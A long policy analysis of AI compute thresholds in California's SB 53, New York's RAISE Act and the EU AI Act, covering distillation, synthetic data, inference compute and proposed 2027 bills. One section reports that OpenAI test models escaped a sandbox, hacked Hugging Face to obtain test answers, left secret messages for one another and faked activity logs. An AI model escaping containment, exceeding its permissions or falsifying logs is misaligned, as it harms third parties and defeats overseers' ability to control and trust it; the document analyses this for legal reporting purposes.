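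The gain also varies by task. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent after fine-tuning on synthetic data. The fine-tuning used about 2 percent as much compute as the original training. Small models that improve this way still seem less flexible than large ones at reasoning across different subjects. A distilled student could therefore be dangerous in one field, such as hacking, without being nearly as capable as its teacher overall.

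### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature wrote a rule for distilled models and then removed it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as first passed, defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered models made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, if the compute cost more than $5 million.

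At about $100 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations. The student in the example would have cost $20 million and would have been a frontier model, whoever trained it. But the Act's duties applied only to a "large developer", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. The teacher's developer, which had spent $220 million, would have needed a published safety protocol and safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm before releasing the student. The unrelated company had spent $20 million and would have had no duties until it had trained six such students.

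The clause had other gaps. "Compute cost" covered only the final training run, so the price of the teacher's outputs would probably not have counted. The definition of distillation covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, so it might not have included a teacher that only graded the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The teacher also had to be above 10^26 operations, so a model distilled from the student would have been outside the clause unless the original teacher had helped to train it too.

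Some of these limits had good reasons. An earlier text of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, had no $5 million floor, so a distilled model could have qualified however little it cost to train. In the version that passed, the student also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher. That requirement would have excluded most cheap imitations, but applying it would have meant testing both models.

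The amending law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole article. The replacement has no distillation clause, so New York will treat both students as California does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the amendments as an effort to bring the two states' laws closer together. New York probably dropped the clause for that reason, not because anyone had shown that it wouldn't work. From 2028, the state's new AI office must publish a yearly report with any legal changes it recommends, which could include a new distillation clause.

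### Adding the teacher's compute

In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, on the legal site Lawfare, Curl (2025) suggests that California may need to count a teacher's compute when deciding whether its student is a frontier model. The student in the example would then total at least 2.2 × 10^26 operations. Curl expects the state's Department of Technology to make the change, but the department can only recommend new definitions, so the legislature would have to act.

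Curl also gives the main objection, that compute is hard to trace from one model to another. Developers don't always publish their totals. Alibaba, for example, did not disclose the training compute for its Qwen models, which many other companies build on. A company that bought outputs from such a model might not know whether that model was above the threshold, and the state might not know either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares the EU, the United States and the UK and finds that none has an independent technical way to check whether developers have used distillation to get round a threshold.

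Even with perfect records, it isn't obvious how much of a teacher's compute should count toward a student's total. A company might train a student on a trillion tokens from one teacher, or on a few thousand answers from each of five. If it had to add every teacher's full total in both cases, a small customer-service model could have a larger legal total than any other model. Curl similarly worries that Airbnb might count as a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, and would limit the term to companies with a substantial AI development business.

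The proposal would cover the unrelated buyer only if California also counted the teacher's compute as the buyer's, even though the buyer did not use that compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. The first would regulate every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, however small. Regulators wouldn't have to work out a combined compute total, but the rule would cover far too many people. It would apply to anyone who fine-tuned a small model on the answers of a leading commercial one. Distillation doesn't require a large team (six people built Orca), so this could mean thousands of hobbyists, students and start-ups.

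Their second remedy would divide the threshold by ten for distilled models, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. They considered the burden manageable because, at the end of 2024, they counted fewer than 20 organisations that had trained a model above 10^25 and fewer than 40 above 10^24. The lower EU figure would still cover models that cost about $1 million to train. They also concede that the number of developers using distillation could grow quickly because it is cheap. A larger problem is that many developers now use some model-written data, so unless the law specified how much makes a model "distilled", the lower threshold could become the usual one.

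| Rule | Student trained by the teacher's developer | Same student trained by an unrelated company |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53; New York as amended | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model; company has no duties |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Frontier model, with full duties | Frontier model, but company is too small to have duties |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
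| Teacher's compute added (Curl) | Frontier model | Frontier model, but company has duties only if the law also attributes the compute to it |
| Every student of a covered teacher (Pistillo and Villalobos) | Covered | Covered |
| Threshold divided by ten (Pistillo and Villalobos) | Covered | Covered |

The choice of rule could depend on the duty. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue that a law can usually drop paperwork that would be repeated for similar models. Rules meant to prevent particular uses or risks may need to cover distilled models to work. For the company in the example, California could accept one risk assessment for teacher and student but require incident reports for both. This would add little work for a company that already has to comply, and none for hobbyists.

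### Training data written by a model

Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. It includes the outputs used in distillation, text that a model has reworded, and games or exercises that a model has generated for itself.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider must count the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data is not publicly accessible. This includes data it discards, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

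This can add a lot to a student's total. Generating a token takes about two operations for each of the teacher's parameters, while training on it takes about six for each of the student's. Take a student with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

If a teacher with a trillion parameters wrote a tenth of those tokens, generating them took:

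2 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the student above the EU threshold. If the teacher had written all the data, generating it would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP, over three times as much as training the student. The EU therefore covers some heavy distillation, even though it doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher.

A provider could get back below the threshold by publishing its synthetic data. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell from other public data. But publishing would give competitors a valuable dataset, which should discourage most companies from doing it just to avoid the rules. The exclusion for failed experiments is less clear. Failed experiments in generating synthetic data don't count if the provider discards the results, but rejected samples from a successful effort do.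 A provider that discards 90 percent of its output might be able to describe part of it as a failed experiment.

The guidelines do not limit the count to data the provider generated itself, so a company that buys private outputs should apparently include the compute the seller used to generate them. The company would know how many tokens it bought but would often have to guess how many parameters the teacher model has.

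Erben, Negele and colleagues proposed a different test, which would count computation that directly updates the model's parameters or produces inputs specific to the model's current state. It would count producing soft labels during training but not generating text that a developer could reuse for any other model, just as nobody counts the effort that went into a standard dataset. This test is easier to apply to purchased text, but it would leave out the 3 × 10^24 FLOP in the example if the provider had stored the teacher's text as an ordinary dataset.

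Their own case study is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which learned from games against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training would have missed more than 99 percent of the operations. The search for moves counts under their test because the games were tailored to the system as it was at that moment.

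SB 53 does not mention synthetic data. When a model generates answers and learns from them in the same reinforcement-learning run, both steps are fairly clearly part of the "computing" for that run. But a developer that builds a synthetic dataset months beforehand can argue that this was preparation, not training. It would be sensible for California to borrow the Commission's approach, but nothing in the statute requires it.

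Neither approach has much effect on data that a small model has reworded. The lecture *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers used a model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite web text in four styles. Training on 85 billion tokens of rewritten text worked about as well as training on 300 billion tokens of the original, roughly a threefold speed-up. A model of that size could rewrite 1.5 trillion tokens for about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of 10^25. Datology AI's *BeyondWeb* reports that a more recent dataset of this type substantially outperforms the best public ones, though the company developed the dataset itself. If a threefold gain held at much larger scale, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2.7 × 10^25. The developer would really have used less compute, so this is closer to ordinary efficiency progress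 than to avoidance.

### Reusing and enlarging existing models

Developers can also save compute by starting from a model they already have. In model expansion, a developer copies a trained model's parameters into part of a larger model, adds new parameters, and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch.

Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which expansion saved about 20 to 76 percent of the compute. The highest saving was for an image model. For the language models they list, the savings were mostly 22 to 60 percent.

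They saw two ways to exploit this. First, a developer could keep the training compute for the small model and the enlarged one each below the threshold, even though the total exceeds it. Current rules largely prevent this when one company does both, because the EU and California add up the stages. Second, a developer could keep even the total below the threshold. With a saving of 50 percent, it could use a total of 6 × 10^25 operations to get a model that would otherwise have taken 1.2 × 10^26.

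For expanded models, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest saving. Few small developers would be affected, since 2 × 10^25 operations cost about $20 million. But the stricter version would be excessive, because it would apply the largest saving, which came from an image model, to every language model, including one for which expansion had saved only a fifth of the compute. It would also encourage developers to waste compute by training from scratch to qualify for the higher threshold.

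Related techniques transfer what one reinforcement-learning agent has learned to another. In "kickstarting", trained agents guide a new one, which may surpass them. In one experiment, the new agent needed only about a tenth as many steps to match an agent trained from scratch. "Reincarnation" reuses an earlier agent's work more generally. It reduced compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the earlier agent, but only by a factor of 2 to 5 when the aim was to beat it. Frontier developers are usually trying to beat their last model, so the smaller saving is more relevant. Pistillo and Villalobos nevertheless apply the tenfold reduction in the threshold to these techniques too.

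### More computation when the model answers

A developer can also improve results without changing the model by spending more compute on inference, as OpenAI probably does with its Pro versions. None of the compute thresholds in force counts inference compute.

In one mathematics test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, ten times as many attempts per problem improved results as much as five times the training compute. If that ratio held for larger models, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would do as well with ten attempts per problem as a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would with one. More generally, they estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The benefit then levels off, though later in mathematics and coding.

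A model usually needs some training before it can reason through questions well. Erben, Negele and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training to improve the model's reasoning, and got a disproportionately large improvement. That post-training compute counts towards a threshold, but the extra computation each time R1 reasons through a question does not. But if a provider keeps the resulting answers private and trains on them, the EU counts the compute used to generate them, because they are synthetic data.

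Pistillo and Villalobos would convert extra inference compute into training compute and add it to the total. A model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 operations per token when answering. If its developer raised that to 10^14, a thousandfold increase, Pistillo and Villalobos would count the model's training compute as 10^26 operations.

Counting inference compute toward the threshold is the remedy most likely to cover too many models. One estimate is that in mathematics and coding, a very large increase in inference compute can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute, so a model trained with only 10^22 operations could count as one trained with 10^26. The same source acknowledges that there were already hundreds of models above 10^23 and even more above 10^22, too many for a regulator to watch. Developers would also no longer know a model's total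 before training it. Anyone who downloaded an open model could push it over the threshold by running it for longer, without telling the developer.

Cost limits the problem somewhat, because a company can't easily offer a service to millions of people if each answer takes a thousand times the usual computation. But an attacker looking for one serious software flaw may need only a few good answers and be willing to pay for them. Arnold and Bernardo point out that, for the same amount of inference compute, a model with more training compute still tends to perform better. Training compute therefore remains useful for ranking models run in the same way, but it can't show how capable a determined user could make a model below the threshold.

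## Powerful models that fall below the line

A legislature can anticipate distillation and split training and write rules about them, because both are choices a developer makes. But models also fall below a threshold without any such choice, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. As a result, a fixed threshold covers less each year, even if every company counts its compute honestly and none tries to avoid the law.

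### How better algorithms erode a fixed number

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It rises when researchers find better model designs, training methods or data. In *Beyond FLOPs*, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind language model that performed about as well as conventional models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Under the formula of six operations per parameter per token, training Griffin would take less than a sixth as much compute as training a conventional model of the same size. *Beyond FLOPs* also cites "mixture of experts" designs, which send each token through only part of the model.

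*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At the lower rate, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 operations today would fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and to the EU's threshold of 10^25 in a little over two years. At the higher rate, it would reach the threshold in under seven months. A legislature that wanted to lower its threshold on a schedule would not know whether to cut it each year to a third, to a sixtieth or to something in between.

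Lawmakers can close a loophole by redrafting the rule, but Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to undo. Barnett expects it could eventually make compute-based rules unworkable, for instance if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Efficiency alone doesn't put the newest models below a threshold, though. A developer can use a threefold gain to build the same model with a third of the compute, or use as much compute as before and get a better model. Companies competing for the lead have good reason to build the better model. The compute in the largest training runs was also growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, which should have pushed more frontier models above a fixed threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported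 that outside analysts thought only a few models had crossed 10^26, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and predicted that other major developers would soon follow. On that view, the models below California's threshold would mostly be older, smaller or cheaper ones.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, some of them far less, and that some had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, he also said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses and that many recent gains came from better algorithms as well as more compute. He thinks progress may speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms,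 even if training runs don't grow much.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. That makes the figure roughly comparable with the total in California's SB 53, which also adds later training to the original run.

SB 53 imposes some duties on a company as a whole and others only for particular models. McCandlish said "most", which suggests that at least one Claude model exceeded 10^26 operations. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue is far above the $500 million that makes a frontier developer a large one. Anthropic must therefore publish and follow a safety framework, but the law requires very little for a Claude model below the compute threshold.

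| Duty under SB 53 (large company) | Model above 10^26 | Model below 10^26, company has another above it | Model below 10^26, company has none above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required, and must cover the model | Required, but need not cover this model | None |
| Transparency report at release | Required | None | None |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Required | None for this model | None |
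| Summaries of risk from internal use | Required | None for this model | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Applies | Covers breaches of SB 53 and dangers from the company's frontier models | None under SB 53 |

The last column shows that a single training run can determine whether a company has duties under SB 53. A company as efficient as Anthropic could have a model as good as a rival's regulated one, but if it had never crossed 10^26 and did not intend to, it would have no duties under the law, whatever its revenue.

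SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one arising from the development, storage or use of a frontier model, as Singer and Phillips-Robins explain. Under that definition, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations can't pose a catastrophic risk, even if it could help someone build a biological weapon. An employee who reported the danger could not rely on SB 53's protection for people who report catastrophic risks. The company also would not have to send the state a summary of what it found when its own staff used the model, because the California Legislature's *CA SB53* requires those summaries only for the internal use of frontier models.

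Anthropic has published system cards for many of its 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. If those models are below the threshold, SB 53 didn't require the cards, and Anthropic could shorten or drop them unless it has committed to them in its own framework.

### Which Claude models are covered

McCandlish named no models, so outsiders can't tell which releases SB 53 covers. On the same LessWrong page, commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thinks the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below it, and that Opus 5 may have been too.

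Nesov's earlier estimate had put the Opus 4 series well above the threshold. He had assumed a model with about 650 billion parameters in use at a time, trained on 120 tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens:

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After Anthropic's disclosure he suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

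Both sets of assumptions are plausible for a leading model, and they put it on opposite sides of California's threshold. The lower figure doesn't independently confirm McCandlish's statement, because Nesov chose it to match. Nesov's estimates rest partly on the likely profit margin from running the model, which depends on how fully Anthropic uses its chips, and outsiders also have to guess that.

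backslashN called the disclosure very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the new methods of 2026 give a threefold saving, a developer using them would still need about 10^26 operations to match it. That is more reassuring for a treaty aimed at very large clusters than for California, whose threshold is 10^26.

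### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the online model library. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' hacking ability, and the models broke in to get the answers to the test, though nobody had told them to attack another company.

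SB 53, written partly for events like this, had been in force for six months. But Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Others have given different reasons. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap to the lack of serious harm and an exclusion for safety evaluations. McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold, according to IT之家.

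The main reason the break-in did not have to be reported is that it caused no serious harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that three of the statute's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so none of those three applied, however much compute OpenAI had used.

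The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, does not require an injury. The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and show materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the incident met any of these conditions.

The evidence of deception has become stronger since they wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions. According to Mission Local, a later investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

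KQED's point about evaluations is too broad. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena reasonably conclude that it was not designed to make models deceive the company or attack an outsider. If the exclusion covered anything that happens during an evaluation, the words "this behavior" would have no purpose.

The remaining condition is catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet, because an intrusion with little damage falls far short of 50 deaths. But the statute lists AI cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models evading their developer's control, among the routes to catastrophe, and this incident involved both, so a court could reasonably rule either way.

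The fact that one model was unreleased explains less than it seems to, because SB 53's duty to report incidents already applies to unreleased frontier models. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation. For incident reporting, the stage of training would matter mainly if a model had not yet passed 10^26 operations when the incident happened, since the statute defines a frontier model by the compute used to train it, regardless of the developer's plans for it.

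If McCandlish is right that none of the models involved passed 10^26 operations, then no frontier model was involved and the four kinds of incident don't matter. But developers usually keep their totals secret, and McCandlish said that Anthropic can't see other companies' training figures. OpenAI or state officials might have told him that the models were below the threshold, but there is no public figure to check this against.

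The state's statements suggest that the reason was the nature of the incident. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That would be an odd defence if the real reason were that the models were too small. Some doubt remains because "threshold" can mean either the severity of an incident or an amount of compute. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that no frontier company had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local takes her to mean the level of threat, but she might have meant compute. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

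State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, believes that his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill's threshold was also 10^26 operations. If the models used too little compute to be covered by SB 53, they probably would not have been covered by SB 1047 either, so Wiener's view only makes sense if at least one of them was above the threshold.

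On the public evidence, the incident fell outside SB 53 mainly because the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. The model may also have been below the compute threshold. To be sure of hearing about the next such case, California would have to both broaden the definition to include harmless break-ins and lower the threshold. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation, which could establish how much compute OpenAI used.

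OpenAI also reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, and its rules cover serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is injured, though a company may also report an incident it doesn't have to.

### Whether compute was only ever a first filter

These two episodes are relevant to Sara Hooker's objections that compute tracks risk poorly and that fixed thresholds go out of date. They are also relevant to Heim and Koessler's reply that compute is only a first filter.

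Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn agree with Hooker on both points. Compute measures one input to training and leaves out the quality of the data and the methods. It also does not directly measure bias or misuse. Singer and Phillips-Robins, who are more sympathetic to SB 53, say its threshold misses risky models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. These were below 10^26 in 2025, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

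California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection in 2024. He vetoed SB 1047 partly because a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties.

The argument that compute is only a first filter is a reasonable defence of thresholds that catch harmless models, since the developers face some paperwork and, in the EU, can contest the classification. It is a weak defence when dangerous models fall below the threshold, because a first filter is useful only if most of the models it exempts from review don't need it. DeepSeek's models were arguably tolerable misses because they were behind the frontier, but the filter was meant to catch models that advance the frontier.

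McCandlish's disclosure therefore supports Hooker's prediction that thresholds would become obsolete, at least for a threshold of 10^26. It is weaker evidence against the EU's system, because a model just under California's threshold is at nearly ten times the EU's, and the Commission, unlike California, can also designate models individually.

The disclosure also does not show that lawmakers should abandon compute as a measure. McCandlish still calls it an important foundation of AI development, but wants regulators to consider capabilities and how fast AI is accelerating research as well. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn accept that companies need a clear rule, and warn that a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty. Governments have also set different thresholds for different dangers, recognising that the same compute can carry very different risks in different fields.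 President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general figure.

Other single measures also miss some improvements in models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which is its models' error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. Loss reflects gains from better pretraining algorithms, which a compute total misses. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts and which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could greatly improve a model's hacking ability without changing its pretraining loss.

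### Telling efficiency from avoidance

A low compute total is weak evidence of avoidance, because training efficiently saves money whether or not a law exists. A smaller model also costs less each time it answers, which adds up for a popular product. The test for avoidance is whether the company would have trained the model differently if the threshold had been somewhere else.

The most direct evidence that a developer stopped training to stay below a threshold would be a training plan that changed for legal reasons. For example, a company might have reserved chips for 1.3 × 10^26 operations, taken legal advice, and stopped at 9.8 × 10^25. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers could train conventional models only up to the threshold, leaving them more prone to error than necessary, but they name no company that has done so. Unlike an efficient model, a model cut short this way might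 have been trained on unusually few tokens for its size, compared with the company's other models, and its error might still have been falling quickly when training stopped.

Comparing total training compute across many models would also help show whether companies are deliberately staying below the threshold. If they were, their models would cluster just below 10^26 operations, with few just above it. Efficiency alone would not explain such a gap. McCandlish's remark that some Claude models used well below 10^26 is evidence against deliberate avoidance for those models, since a company trying to get the most out of an unregulated model would use nearly as much compute as the threshold allows.

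A regulator should also compare the compute a developer counts with the compute it used. If a model performs far better than the developer's scaling curves predict from its official total, the developer may have found a better algorithm, which should also improve its next models. Or the improvement may have come from work outside the total, such as training a large teacher model. Nesov speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 may have benefited from distillation from the larger Mythos 5. If he is right, the official total understated the compute behind the model, but that would not show that the developer wanted to avoid SB 53.

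Anthropic had little to gain from avoiding the threshold. It is probably a large frontier developer already, it publishes system cards anyway, and its models would have to be below 10^25 to escape the EU's presumption of systemic risk. It also volunteered the information at some competitive disadvantage, and has asked for a threshold of 10^25, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. A company using the higher threshold to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do either. But this evidence concerns only Anthropic's motives, and would not apply to a developer that kept its compute totals secret, published nothing about its models and opposed any change to the threshold.

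Most of the better evidence is in training plans and internal messages that only the company has. SB 53 doesn't require a company to tell the state that a model was just under the threshold.

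## How lawmakers have moved the line

As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the most capable models unless someone changes the number. How long a threshold law stays effective therefore depends on who can change the number and how long that takes. In December 2026, two California legislators introduced bills that use a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state's present figure. The AI company Anthropic has asked Congress to adopt the same threshold.

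### Who can change the number

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can't change the threshold itself. It reports to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to make the change. In August 2026 the State of California's schedule of agency reports listed no report as filed.

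This process is slow. The department accepted public input only until 1 June 2026, and an ordinary California statute passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months later. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, at the low end of published estimates, it would fall nearly sixfold in that time. The Hugging Face break-in and Sam McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's training compute both came after the June deadline, though the department must also assess recent developments itself.

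The department's instructions are hard to satisfy with a single compute threshold. The term "frontier model" is supposed to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If, as McCandlish says, some Claude models below the current threshold advanced the frontier, that threshold is too high, but a lower one would cover many models well behind the frontier. The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits SB 53's purposes.

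California has twice considered a faster procedure. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a "covered model" by regulation, with a board's approval, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. If the agency missed its deadline, the old definition would have stayed in force. The department's first report on SB 53 is also due on 1 January 2027, but it will only be advisory.

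In July 2025 the draft of SB 53 still let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" through rulemaking, according to a California State Assembly analysis. By September legislators had removed that power. A later Assembly analysis lists this among several changes made to address opponents' concerns, along with dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to legislators, since moving the number changes who the law covers and companies may distrust an agency that can widen its own reach, but doing so delays changes. The California Legislature anticipated part of this problem when it wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

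The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it do so by delegated act, a binding measure it adopts under a power the legislators have given it. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the article mentions more efficient algorithms and hardware. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Including drafting and consultation with national experts, a change would probably take most of a year. The Center still gave the threshold as 10^25 in late August 2026, so the Commission had not changed it by then.

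It isn't clear whether the Commission should raise or lower its threshold. The Center cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which is a reason to raise a threshold meant for a handful of models. But some capable models are trained with little compute, which favors lowering it. The EU's definition refers to the most advanced models, so the Commission could end up raising its threshold while California lowers its own.

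A new statute can change anything, including what counts towards the total, but how quickly lawmakers can enact one depends on politics. New York replaced its whole definition about three months after the governor signed the first version, because she had already negotiated the changes. The limits in California's SB 27, one of the December bills, would start on 1 April 2027, less than three months after the legislative session gets going. A California law that takes effect that early normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

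### California's November report

In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends changes to the state's AI safety laws. Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered the review and appointed four outside experts to advise on it. The governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state should set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", whereas SB 53 largely lets companies write their own. According to the same document, the state should also be able to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

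The governor's recommendations do not include a compute threshold. Taken literally, standards for "all AI companies" could not be avoided by staying under one. They would also apply to a two-person start-up whose model sorts invoices, so legislators would still have to decide which standards suit which companies.

The recommendation on timing may do more to prevent avoidance. Companies would need independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment, so they could not postpone the tests by keeping a model unreleased or calling a large upgrade a minor version.

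### AB 1 and the lower line

On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53. In *RTFB* ("Read the Bill"), Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as SB 53 with evaluators embedded in companies, real enforcement, recursive self-improvement added as a catastrophic risk, and a threshold of 10^25. He endorses the bill and expects legislators to fix some technical problems. He says AB 1 and SB 27 implement the November report and in places go further.

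Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring both bills. White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that he has also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. If the bills reach the governor's desk after Xavier Becerra succeeds Newsom in January, Becerra will decide on them.

SB 53 ties many of its other rules to the term "frontier model", so lowering the compute threshold would extend those rules to more models. If AB 1 keeps that structure, it would protect, for example, an employee who reported a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic would also have to publish a transparency report for any new Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and the state could penalise it for failing to do so.

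### SB 27 and the waiting period

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, targets what large AI companies do with their models internally. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain its terms in *Analyzing SB 27*. They work with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

SB 27 would apply to any "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets five companies.

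The bill would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would also make the company wait before using a new model for that research. During the wait, the company could train the model, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

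The waiting period runs from the last change to the model's weights. If legislators chose 90 days, a company that finished a model on 1 May could use it for research from 30 July. If it fine-tuned the model on 1 July, it would have to wait until 29 September to use the new version. The wait would be the same whether the company called that version 5.1, 6 or nothing, and nobody would have to judge whether the change was "substantial". Splitting training into many small rounds wouldn't avoid the wait, because each round would restart it.

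The company would presumably keep a frozen copy of the May version and use that from 30 July, since its weights had not changed. Its researchers would then work with models at least 90 days old while customers had the newest one, which seems to be the bill's purpose.

Under a test based on weights, a company could give an unchanged model better tools or much more computation per answer without restarting the clock, even though those changes can matter more than light fine-tuning. But a trivial correction to the weights would restart it, so a company might put off a safety fix to a model its researchers were about to start using. It could avoid the restart by fixing a copy, but its researchers would then be working with the unfixed version.

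### Ways around SB 27

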